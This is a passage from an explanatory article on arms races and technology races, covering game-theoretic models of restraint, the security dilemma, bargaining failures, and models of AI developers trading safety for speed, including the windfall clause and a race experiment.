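# Arms races over transformative technology: cooperation, verification and secrecy

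## What an arms race is and which games describe it

An arms race is a competition in which each of two rivals builds up weapons or military technology largely because the other does. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Arms races are expensive, and the rivals may end them no safer than they began. Scholars study them through the historical record and through game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They now apply the same tools to technologies that could endanger everyone, such as engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. For these technologies, the practical questions are when rivals can agree to hold back, how each could check that the other has kept its word, and what each gains from secrecy.

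In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Huntington (1958) defined an arms race as two states or coalitions continually adding to their armaments in peacetime, in competition with each other, because of conflicting aims or mutual fear. The two sides must be responding to each other, so he did not count the growth of the United States Navy in the 1880s and 1890s, which apparently happened without regard to any other power. Governments also buy weapons for domestic reasons, to support an industry or reduce unemployment. Huntington listed thirteen races, starting with the Anglo-French naval race of 1840. He thought arms races were fairly modern because earlier states had competed for what gave them military power at the time, which was money in the seventeenth century and territory in the eighteenth.

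### Racing for numbers and racing to be first

Rivals can compete to hold more of a weapon that both already know how to make, or to be first with one that neither has. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call the first a quantitative race, in which states accumulate arms while the level of technology stays fixed. A race to be first with a new capability is a technology race. The effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany did is the usual example, although Huntington's definition, which covers only peacetime, would exclude it. Many rivalries mix the two. Britain and Germany, for example, competed over both the number of their battleships and the size and power of each new ship.

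A navy with too few ships can build more, but a country that falls behind in a technology race can find it much harder to catch up, because its rival's advantage may arrive all at once. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi, 1999) gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Had it worked, it might have made Soviet nuclear weapons much less valuable and left the United States dominant. An earlier theoretical paper, *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (Koubi, 1998), found that countries put the most resources into a new weapon when they are level with each other. The leader outspends the laggard, and both try harder as the laggard catches up. Developing a new technology can also go wrong and harm every competitor, a danger that mostly doesn't arise when countries build more battleships.

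### Four games

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain or to arm, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything the player cares about. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other. Neither player can gain by changing its choice alone, but the outcome can still be bad for both.

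The tables below all use the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, and A's payoff comes first in each cell. The games differ only in which payoffs go with which outcomes.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to arm alone. If B does not arm, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by not arming; if B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 0 by not arming. A therefore does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true of B. The only equilibrium is for both to arm and get 2 each, even though they would get 3 each if neither armed. Trust does not help, because a state would still arm even if it were sure its rival would not. Repeating the game might help. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that if the players expect to meet again indefinitely, arming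 is no longer the only rational choice, and the situation comes to resemble the assurance game.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both players. The second name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Each player's best response is to do what the other does, so there are two equilibria, one where both show restraint and one where both arm. Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other.

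| Chicken | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

In chicken, mutual arming is the worst outcome for both states, and each does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. In every equilibrium except one in which both choose at random, one state arms and the other gives way. Each state therefore has an incentive to commit to arming first and visibly. Doubt also has a different effect than in the assurance game. A state that thinks its rival may arm regardless has a reason to hold back, so uncertainty can promote peace in games of this kind, as Baliga and Sjöström (2011) note in *The Hobbesian Trap*.

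| Deadlock | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

In deadlock, as in the prisoner's dilemma, both states arm. But in deadlock both prefer mutual arming to mutual restraint, so neither would gain from a treaty that restrained them equally.

The prisoner's dilemma, deadlock and the bad equilibrium of the assurance game look the same from outside, because both states arm in each, but the remedies differ a lot. Reassurance can be enough in an assurance game but doesn't help in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A threat to arm regardless may win a game of chicken, but in an assurance game it produces the race both sides wanted to avoid.

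Officials do sometimes reason in these terms. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about rival British and Russian railways near the Persian–Afghan border. Nicholson reckoned that if both sides built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off than before, but that if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. He concluded that Britain should build. He never considered the case in which neither did. By his reasoning, Britain would then have been as secure as if both had built, and richer, which rules out deadlock. He did not say whether Britain would have preferred this outcome to building alone, as in an assurance game, or the reverse, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

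### The security dilemma

Take the assurance table, and let p be the probability that A assigns to B's restraint. If A restrains, it gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, or 4p on average. If A arms, it gets 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, or 2 + p. Restraint pays when

$$4p \ge 2 + p, \quad \text{that is, when } p \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

So a state that prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome will still arm if it thinks its rival is 60% likely to show restraint. If the rival reasons the same way, both arm, which confirms each state's doubts about the other.

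The threshold depends heavily on the payoff to a state that shows restraint when its rival does not. If that payoff rises from 0 to 1, the required confidence falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the problem more than anything else, and that states which could survive being cheated can wait and see. He cites the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides in effect disagreed about this payoff. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough that a Soviet lead would not endanger it, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe nearly certain.

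A state may doubt a rival that wants restraint, partly because the steps that make one state safer often make another less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma, though some scholars use the term more loosely, for prisoner's dilemmas as well. Britain, for example, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy able to do that could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so it threatened Germany whatever the British intended. The security dilemma is also called Schelling's dilemma, after the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 parable of an armed householder who meets a burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to.

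Game theorists model the doubt as incomplete information, which means that a player knows its own payoffs but not its rival's. In the version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, a state is either "normal", with assurance payoffs, or "bad", in which case it always arms. Write b for the probability that the rival is bad. Set the payoff of mutual arming at 0 and that of mutual restraint at 1, let g be the payoff of arming alone and let l be the loss from restraining alone. A normal state can restrain only if

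$$b \le \frac{1-g}{1-g+l}.$$

On this scale, the assurance table above has g = 1/2 and l = 1, so the limit is 1/3, which matches the required confidence of 2/3. Peace requires each state's mistrust of the other to be below the limit. If A mistrusts B too much, A must arm even if everybody knows that A is normal, and B foresees this and arms as well. Low mistrust makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual arming remains an equilibrium however much the two states trust each other.

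The order of moves also matters, because going first can help peace if the other side can see the move clearly. Suppose A moves first and B watches and answers in kind. If A arms, it gets 2 for certain, because B will arm in reply. If A restrains, it gets 4 if B is normal and 0 if B is bad. A can therefore restrain as long as b is at most 1/2, compared with 1/3 when both sides choose simultaneously. The gain shrinks if B sometimes mistakes restraint for arming, and in this example it disappears once B does so a quarter of the time.

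Arming also changes what rivals believe about each other. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, modelled this in response to those who attributed such suspicion to psychological bias, and found that a build-up should raise fears even among entirely rational observers. For example, suppose A thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B is bad. Bad states always build, and normal states build half the time, out of fear. If A then sees B building, by Bayes' rule the chance that B is bad rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375), or 40%. This takes mistrust above the limit of 1/3, though B may well have built only because it was afraid. A state can also show benign intentions by not building, and Kydd found that weak states, and those for which a race or a war would be especially costly, are the most likely to do so. The gesture has to carry some military risk, since an aggressor would otherwise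 make it too.

Baliga and Sjöström show how a small initial fear can spread widely. In their model, states have different costs of arming, and each knows only its own. For illustration, suppose these costs are spread evenly between 0 and 5, arming against a restrained rival brings a gain of 1, and restraint against an armed rival brings a loss of 6.

1. A state whose cost is below 1 arms whatever it expects. One state in five is like this.
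2. That one-in-five risk is enough to make every state with a cost below 2 arm in self-defence.
3. Now two states in five will arm, which pushes the cutoff up to 3, then to 4, then to 5.

Every state arms, though four in five would have held back if they had been sure their rivals would too. This result requires that arming not be too costly for any state. If costs are spread between 0 and 10 instead, the process stops at a cutoff of 2, and 20% of states arm, half of them out of fear. The result also requires some states to be close to the margin at every step. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model has only two types, with a wide gap between them, so mistrust does no harm until it crosses the limit.

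States can't easily talk their way out of an arms race. Each wants its rival to show restraint, so aggressive states will claim to want peace along with the rest. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which talk does work. Moderately tough states announce that they are tough, so that they know what the rival will do and can match it. The states that still claim to want peace are then either very aggressive or truly peaceable, and if the very aggressive ones are rare enough, the peaceable ones can risk restraint. If aggressive states are too common, no message helps.

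The type of weapon affects g and l. If attack is easier than defence, the side that arms first gains more and the side that waits loses more, which worsens the security dilemma. This is the argument for treaties that restrict only offensive weapons. But according to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), critics doubt that weapons divide clearly into offensive and defensive, or that governments can tell which kind a rival is deploying.

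In later work, Kydd judged that conflicts between two states that both want only security make up a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this holds for a single encounter but not necessarily for a long rivalry. They find that if neither side knows when the other has misread it, conflict between such states can stay fairly likely even when misreadings are very rare.

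### Why rivals do not simply agree

If both states would be better off restraining themselves, why don't they negotiate an agreement to do so? Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks the same question about war. Suppose that two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, that each has an even chance of winning it by force, and that fighting would cost each of them 20. War is then worth 30 to each state, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 30. Such a deal is possible as long as war is costly, so it is not enough to explain war by saying that no world government exists to prevent it, or that states fear each other. Fearon objects that security-dilemma arguments in particular rarely explain what stops the two sides from bargaining.

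The same reasoning applies to arming. If both sides spend heavily and end with the same balance of forces, they could have kept that balance for less. If one side would have pulled ahead, a treaty could in principle grant it that lead and spare both the expense. The naval agreements between the world wars partly did this, limiting Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten allowed to the United States and to Britain. The reasoning also means that deadlock need not rule out an agreement. The only agreement in its table is equal restraint, and two states that both reject that might still accept unequal terms.

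The extension is looser than the original, however. Weapons may be useful against third parties, so not all the spending is waste. And Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that bargaining over shares of a pie describes technology races poorly, because the winner may gain a sudden and very large advantage. A rival might not believe that it would keep any share it was offered once the other side had won. That seems right as a reason to doubt a promise to share the gain from avoiding a costly or dangerous race, but the gain still exists.

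Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states miss bargains that would benefit both. The first is that each side has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. Each knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and can get better terms by bluffing. The second is a commitment problem, in which nobody can enforce the deal and at least one side would gain by breaking it later. Fearon also considers disputes over things that cannot be divided, but thinks them less important. Both main reasons appear in the simple games. In the assurance game, only doubt about the rival prevents cooperation, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each side would break the agreement even if it knew everything about the other. Inspections might ease both problems, but they let a rival look inside. The two sides would still have to agree on terms, and Weisiger (2024) notes in *Obstacles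 to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that each may hold back for fear that looking eager will invite the other to ask for more.

### Do arms races lead to war?

The statistical evidence is mixed. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise it, early studies by Richardson (1960) and Wallace (1979 and 1982) found that rapid arming and the outbreak of war tend to go together. Horn (1987) found no added risk from brief bursts of arming, and Sample (1997) found that most races raise the probability of conflict, but not nuclear build-ups or races between bitter rivals. Huntington expected war to be more likely in short races and in races for numbers. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, its editors classified the thirteen races: five had ended in war after about five years on average, three in arms control after about ten, and four had petered out after about twenty,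 with the Soviet–American race still running. This fits his view on short races but is weak support for it, because war cuts a race short, so races that end in war would tend to be short anyway. Four of the five races that ended in war ended in the Second World War, so they are not independent cases. A correlation also does not show that arming causes war, since states that expect to fight have good reason to arm first.

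## Why competitors cut safety to win

In the games in the previous section, each state chose either to restrain itself or to arm. In a technology race the choice is more often one of degree, because a competitor can test its work thoroughly, a little or not at all. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice, and most later work starts from it. The model is about artificial intelligence, but the mathematics fits any race in which the winner gains a lot and a careless winner can harm everyone.

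### Trading safety for speed

In the model, n competitors race to build a technology. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its performance is c − s, and the competitor with the highest performance wins. The winner's technology works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other competitors, and a disaster is worth 0 to all. Enmity, e, is 0 for competitors that don't mind who wins and 1 for those that find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

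The spread of capability, μ, determines how much talent and resources matter compared with cutting corners. Going from full safety to none adds 1 to a competitor's performance. This gain will seldom make up for low capability if μ is 10, but nearly always will if μ is 0.1.

The easiest case to solve is one in which no competitor knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote. Research groups knew their staff and funding, but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Since all the competitors are in the same position, they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n competitors wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε.

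1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Its capability could lie anywhere in a range of length μ, so an extra ε of performance turns a narrow loss into a win with that probability.
2. Winning is worth s on average, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ.
3. The competitor would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected cost is ε/n.

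In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If μ is at least en, everyone chooses full safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). The table shows what happens as each quantity changes.

| μ | e | n | Safety s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 25% |
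| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.63 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.40 | 60% |

More competitors make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win. A competitor's carelessness matters only if that competitor wins, so the expected harm from cutting safety falls as n rises, while cutting safety still raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.

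The first row of the table works much like a prisoner's dilemma. If both competitors kept to full safety, each would win half the time, for an average payoff of 0.5. In equilibrium each still wins half the time, but half of those wins end in disaster, so the average payoff is only 0.25. Full safety isn't stable, because a competitor that alone dropped to 0.9 would win 59.5% of the time and raise its average payoff to 0.54. If the two then took turns choosing their best response to each other, safety would fall from 1 to 0.82, then to 0.70, then to 0.62, and on towards 0.5. Below 0.5, the extra risk of disaster outweighs the extra chance of winning.

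Armstrong and colleagues thought that the technology largely determines μ, though funders could favour lines of research where cutting safety gives little advantage. They thought enmity and the number of competitors were easier to change, by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging rival projects.

These percentages show the direction of each effect but are not forecasts, since nobody has measured μ or e for a real race. The model also assumes that every unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount. Safety work sometimes improves a product's performance, and the pressure to skip it is then weaker.

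### How much a small lead counts

Armstrong's winner is always the competitor with the highest performance, even if it leads by a hair. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let the lead change only the odds. In their version two states race, and if k is performance, A wins with probability

$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-m\,(k_A - k_B)\right)}.$$

Economists call this kind of formula a contest function. The number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. At m = 0, each state has a 50% chance whatever the two states do. A lead of 0.1 gives A a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 62% at m = 5, 73% at m = 10 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

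Competitors have reason to cut safety only if doing so meaningfully improves their chance of winning, so higher decisiveness (m) usually means more danger. For two states with μ = 1 and e = 1, neither of which knows its own or its rival's capability, the chance of disaster is zero at m = 2, 12% at m = 3, 31% at m = 5 and 42% at m = 10. As m increases further, the chance approaches the 50% found in Armstrong's model. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with m whenever states do not know their rival's capability, except where it stays at zero. When states do know their rival's capability, the proof covers only very low and very high m.

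Decisiveness is probably low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear. States act on what they believe about decisiveness, so exaggerated claims that success is close and certain could make a race more dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find this pattern in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, took up 0.4% of national income. The timing fits the pattern but is weak evidence about safety, because physicists can publish openly without being careful. The United States had also entered the war in the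 meantime, which would have sped up the work anyway.

Both models so far assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. This assumption often fails because the loser can also have an accident during development. Pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times, for example. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety be a weighted average of the two states' safety levels, with weight γ on the winner and 1 − γ on the loser. If neither state knows any capability and e = 1, each state's safety is γ times what it was before. In the first row of the table above, giving the two states equal weight cuts safety from 0.50 to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%.

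This happens because one state's care now partly benefits its rival, in the cases where the rival wins. A state that considers its rival's success no better than a disaster places no value on that benefit. Lower enmity weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. At e = 0.5, two states that would have chosen full safety end up with a 25% chance of disaster.

When one competitor cares less about disasters, its rival also becomes less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may care less about disasters, and that a democracy would therefore choose less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

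### Igniting the atmosphere

Writers on technology races often cite a secret meeting in Berkeley, California, in the summer of 1942, where physicists discussed how to build a nuclear bomb. Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the oceans and destroy all complex life on Earth. Such a reaction could spread only if it released energy faster than the heated material lost it. The physicists found flaws in Teller's calculation and concluded that ignition was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945.

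Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a case of a state choosing speed over safety, partly out of fear of a German bomb. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) open *Safety Not Guaranteed* with the same story and also point to Germany. Both papers cite the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* for it, but only Emery-Xu and colleagues add that Teller privately urged the government to delay to allow more calculations and tests. They give no source for this, so it is best treated as unconfirmed.

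The episode fits the models poorly in two other ways. First, the physicists did the safety calculations, and neither paper identifies a check they skipped to beat Germany. Second, Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test, so fear of a German bomb helps explain why the programme began and moved so fast, but not why the test went ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become clear. The United States was still at war with Japan, and a large programme close to success is hard to stop. The episode does show that scientists can face a small chance of a disaster that would harm every country equally, and that a government can accept that chance on everyone's behalf.

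### When a laggard gambles

Competitors in Armstrong's model choose only once, but a working paper by Stafford and colleagues models two states that can wait and learn. Each state's knowledge has three levels, and in every period the state has some chance of moving up one. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or hold off. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. At the third level the technology is safe and certain to work, so both states would like to wait until they reach it, but the rival might win first.

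Suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it tries its crude version once, it has a 30% chance of winning the race, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing anyway. Let the harm from a disaster be 1 and the harm from losing be e, the laggard's enmity. Trying has an expected harm of 0.2 + 0.5e, compared with e for waiting, so trying is better if e is above 0.4. If the chance of winning were only 5%, with the same risk of disaster, e would have to be above 0.8. So a laggard gambles only when it badly wants to avoid losing and has a decent chance of winning.

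A laggard that catches up has less reason to gamble, because it can deploy something just as powerful at lower risk and has an even chance of winning if it waits. Stafford and colleagues find that a race with a gap is more dangerous than a close one when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable. The leader may also act early, to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back until it draws level, so catching up makes the race more dangerous. When enmity is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe. These results hold only for a range of values, and they assume that each state can see how much the other knows. When there are several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues consider only the least dangerous one, so real rivals could do worse.

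The same model shows how safer technology can lead to riskier use, which Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is a level behind, and the weaker version carries a fixed 5% risk of disaster. If the most powerful version carries a 25% risk at each use, both states hold off at first and, if they draw level, use only the weaker version. The overall chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4%. If research cuts the 25% risk to 15%, both states deploy their most powerful version immediately, and the overall chance rises to about 16%.

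Once states are using the most powerful version, further safety improvements reduce the danger. Safety research is therefore more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states will deploy the technology anyway. Stafford and colleagues suggest that fully autonomous weapons may be a case where safety improvements increase the danger. Major powers have held back from fielding them for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement might persuade governments to go ahead while large risks remain. This possibility matters for deciding when to share a modest safety improvement, but it is a weak argument against doing the research, because a large enough improvement lowers the risk whatever states do.

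### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests whether people who fall behind in a race take more risks. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. They could see what the other had done. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending each round.

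The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winning or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The incentives resemble those in Armstrong's model. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each, and two who always chose Unsafe would average about 7 each. But against a rival who always chose Safe, a player could win with a single Unsafe round, which would carry only a 10% risk of a setback and bring in about 99 units on average.

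Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the results supported neither. They expected more caution in the 90% group than in the 60% group, but players in both chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. In the 10% group, which they added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That is about a third of a standard deviation more than in the other groups, a modest difference for such a large drop in risk. One reason may be that a single Unsafe round was a good bet against a cautious rival in every group.

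The other findings come from analyses that the researchers devised after seeing these results. The clearest finding is that players responded to their rivals. In the simplest analysis of this, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds when both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. But after rounds when a player had chosen Unsafe, players who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again. Because players usually got ahead by choosing Unsafe, the effect of their position is hard to separate from a habit of choosing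 Unsafe.

The experiment also differs from the models in that a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so nobody had to weigh the risk of a shared disaster. Every participant had a rival, so the results cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Players' choices also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race, so the association between one player's move and the next may not be causal.

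### When speed may need no restraint

Han and other colleagues have also modelled a population of developers that copy whichever strategy is most successful, using the kind of evolutionary model biologists use to study animal behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) sets out the conditions that Han's group had derived earlier. In the model, some developers always follow safety precautions and others never do. Those that never do work v times as fast, but with probability r they suffer a disaster and lose everything.

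Suppose that the final prize is large and near enough to outweigh everything else. Two careful developers finish together and split it. Two careless ones also split it, but they get it v times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − r. They do better than the careful pair if

$$v(1-r) > 1.$$

Whether carelessness spreads is a different question. A careful developer gets half the prize against another careful one, and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer gets the whole prize against a careful one and half against another careless one, in both cases v times as fast and with probability 1 − r. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, carelessness pays better when

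$$3v(1-r) > 1.$$

If careless developers are one and a half times as fast as careful ones, carelessness is better for both when the risk is below 33%, and care spreads without intervention when the risk is above 78%. Between these values, developers become careless even though they would all be better off careful. In the model, regulation that slows them down is warranted only in this range.

The model can instead recommend that a regulator encourage developers to take more risks, if the regulator wants them to earn as much as possible. This can happen when the final prize is so distant that developers care mostly about income from the products they sell along the way, and customers often find out about careless work and refuse to buy it. In one set of values that Cimpeanu and colleagues use, two careful developers earn 1 each per round and two careless ones earn 1.5(1 − r) each, where r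 is the risk. Both would therefore earn more by being careless if the risk were below a third. Care spreads anyway, because a careful developer takes the whole market whenever customers find out that its rival has been careless.

These conclusions depend on who suffers in a disaster. In this model, the careless developer loses its own gains and nobody else is harmed, so the model supports leaving developers alone even when each runs a 30% risk of disaster. That may be reasonable for a product failure that ruins only its maker, but it would be absurd for an accident that killed bystanders, and it does not carry over to the earlier models, where disasters are shared.

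Cimpeanu and colleagues add that developers are not all equally connected. In their simulations, carelessness was less common when a few developers had many more connections than the rest. Arranging developers on a regular grid made almost no difference. Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model to the results of their experiment, adding strategies that copy the rival's last move. The model fitted best when success had very little influence on which strategies spread, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that people settle on the strategies that succeed.

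### Sharing the prize

In Armstrong's model, competitors cut safety because losing is much worse for them than winning. An agreement to share the prize would narrow that gap. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed one such agreement, the windfall clause, in 2020. Under it, AI firms would promise in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profits. Bova, Müller and Harack added this promise to Armstrong's model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

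Let w be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Firms may like the causes that receive it less than they like having the money, so let d measure how bad the donation is in their eyes, from 0 (as good as winning the money themselves) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If the technology works, the winner gets (1 − w) + w(1 − d), which is 1 − wd, and each loser gets (1 − w)(1 − e) + w(1 − d). The gap between them has shrunk from e to (1 − w)e. Relative to what the winner now gets, enmity becomes

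$$e' = e \times \frac{1-w}{1-wd}.$$

Firms then behave as they would in the original model with e′ in place of e. Take two firms with μ = 1 and e = 1, which face a 50% chance of disaster. If they pledge half the prize to causes with d = 0.2, enmity falls to 0.56, safety rises from 0.50 to 0.90 and the chance of disaster drops to 10%. Each firm's average payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.59, even though the winner gives away half its prize. A pledge of 56% would be enough for full safety.

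Firms would refuse to sign if they disliked the causes too much, but Bova and colleagues find that they will accept less attractive causes as the race becomes more dangerous, because they have more to gain from making it safe. To stop firms from benefiting from a safer race without pledging anything, the clause could take effect only once every competitor has signed.

It is harder to make sure that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues call the clause highly credible, mainly because firms would rarely want to abandon it during the race, once they had learned how capable each of them was. One exception is a leader so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway, since it gains nothing from the clause. More importantly, the result covers only firms that are still racing. Once a firm has won, the clause can no longer affect the race, and the firm would be better off keeping the money. Bova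 and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts, but reply that firms have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit themselves. That incentive does not guarantee that a credible way exists, which is Fearon's commitment problem again.

Doubt about whether the winner will pay weakens the clause while the race is still on. If the two firms in the example expect any winner to pay only half the time, the pledge has the same effect as one half as large, and the chance of disaster goes back up from 10% to 37%. A firm could make its promise more believable by placing shares with a trustee before the race is decided, so that it would have to take the shares back to keep the prize. States would find it harder to make such a promise believable, because no court could make a victorious state pay, and military superiority is much harder to give away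 than profit.

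## How knowing a rival's progress changes the danger

In the simplest version of the race, no competitor knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Most real competitors know more. A government with a secret weapons programme roughly knows its own progress but has to guess at its rival's. This is called private information. When tests, publications or spies reveal everyone's progress, the information is public. Armstrong and colleagues found that competitors in their model are safest when they know nothing, even though openness removes some of the doubt behind the security dilemma. In the model, the race becomes more dangerous even if each competitor learns only its own capability. They describe this as an information hazard, harm that arises because true information becomes known.

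### When competitors know only their own capability

Suppose a competitor learns that its capability is x. The higher x is, the more likely it is to win, and the more it stands to lose by being careless. As a guess, let every competitor's safety s be the same fraction k of its capability, so that s = kx. To find k, consider a race with one rival and suppose the competitor lowers its safety by a small amount ε.

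1. Performance is capability minus safety, so the rival's performance is (1 − k) times its capability. An extra ε of performance is enough to beat a rival that is more capable by up to ε/(1 − k). The chance that the rival falls in this narrow band is ε/((1 − k)μ).
2. A rival in the band has almost the same capability, and so almost the same safety. Beating it instead of losing to it is worth se, or kxe.
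3. The competitor would have won anyway with probability x/μ, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

$$\frac{kxe}{(1-k)\mu} = \frac{x}{\mu}, \quad \text{so} \quad k = \frac{1}{1+e}.$$

With n competitors there are n − 1 rivals to overtake, and the same steps give

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{en-e+1},$$

up to a maximum of 1. If e = 1 and there is one rival, a competitor with capability 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.1, one with capability 1 chooses 0.5, and one with capability 2 or more takes every precaution.

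The danger comes from weak competitors that win. A weak competitor expects to lose, so its carelessness will rarely harm it, and it gambles on the small chance that its rival is even weaker. A competitor with no capability is sure to lose, so it gives up nothing by dropping every precaution. A slightly stronger one then has to cut its own safety to stay ahead, which puts the same pressure on the next strongest, and so on.

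The spread of capability, μ, has dropped out of the formula for safety. It still affects the chance of disaster, because a wider spread makes it less likely that the winner is weak. Averaging over the possible winners, the risk for two competitors is

$$1-\frac{2\mu}{3(1+e)} \ \text{ if } \mu < 1+e, \qquad \frac{(1+e)^2}{3\mu^2} \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Extra competitors can make this race safer, which never happens in the other two conditions. At e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two competitors to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because the best of five is very unlikely to be weak. At μ = 1 and the same e, the same increase raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

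### When everyone can see the gap

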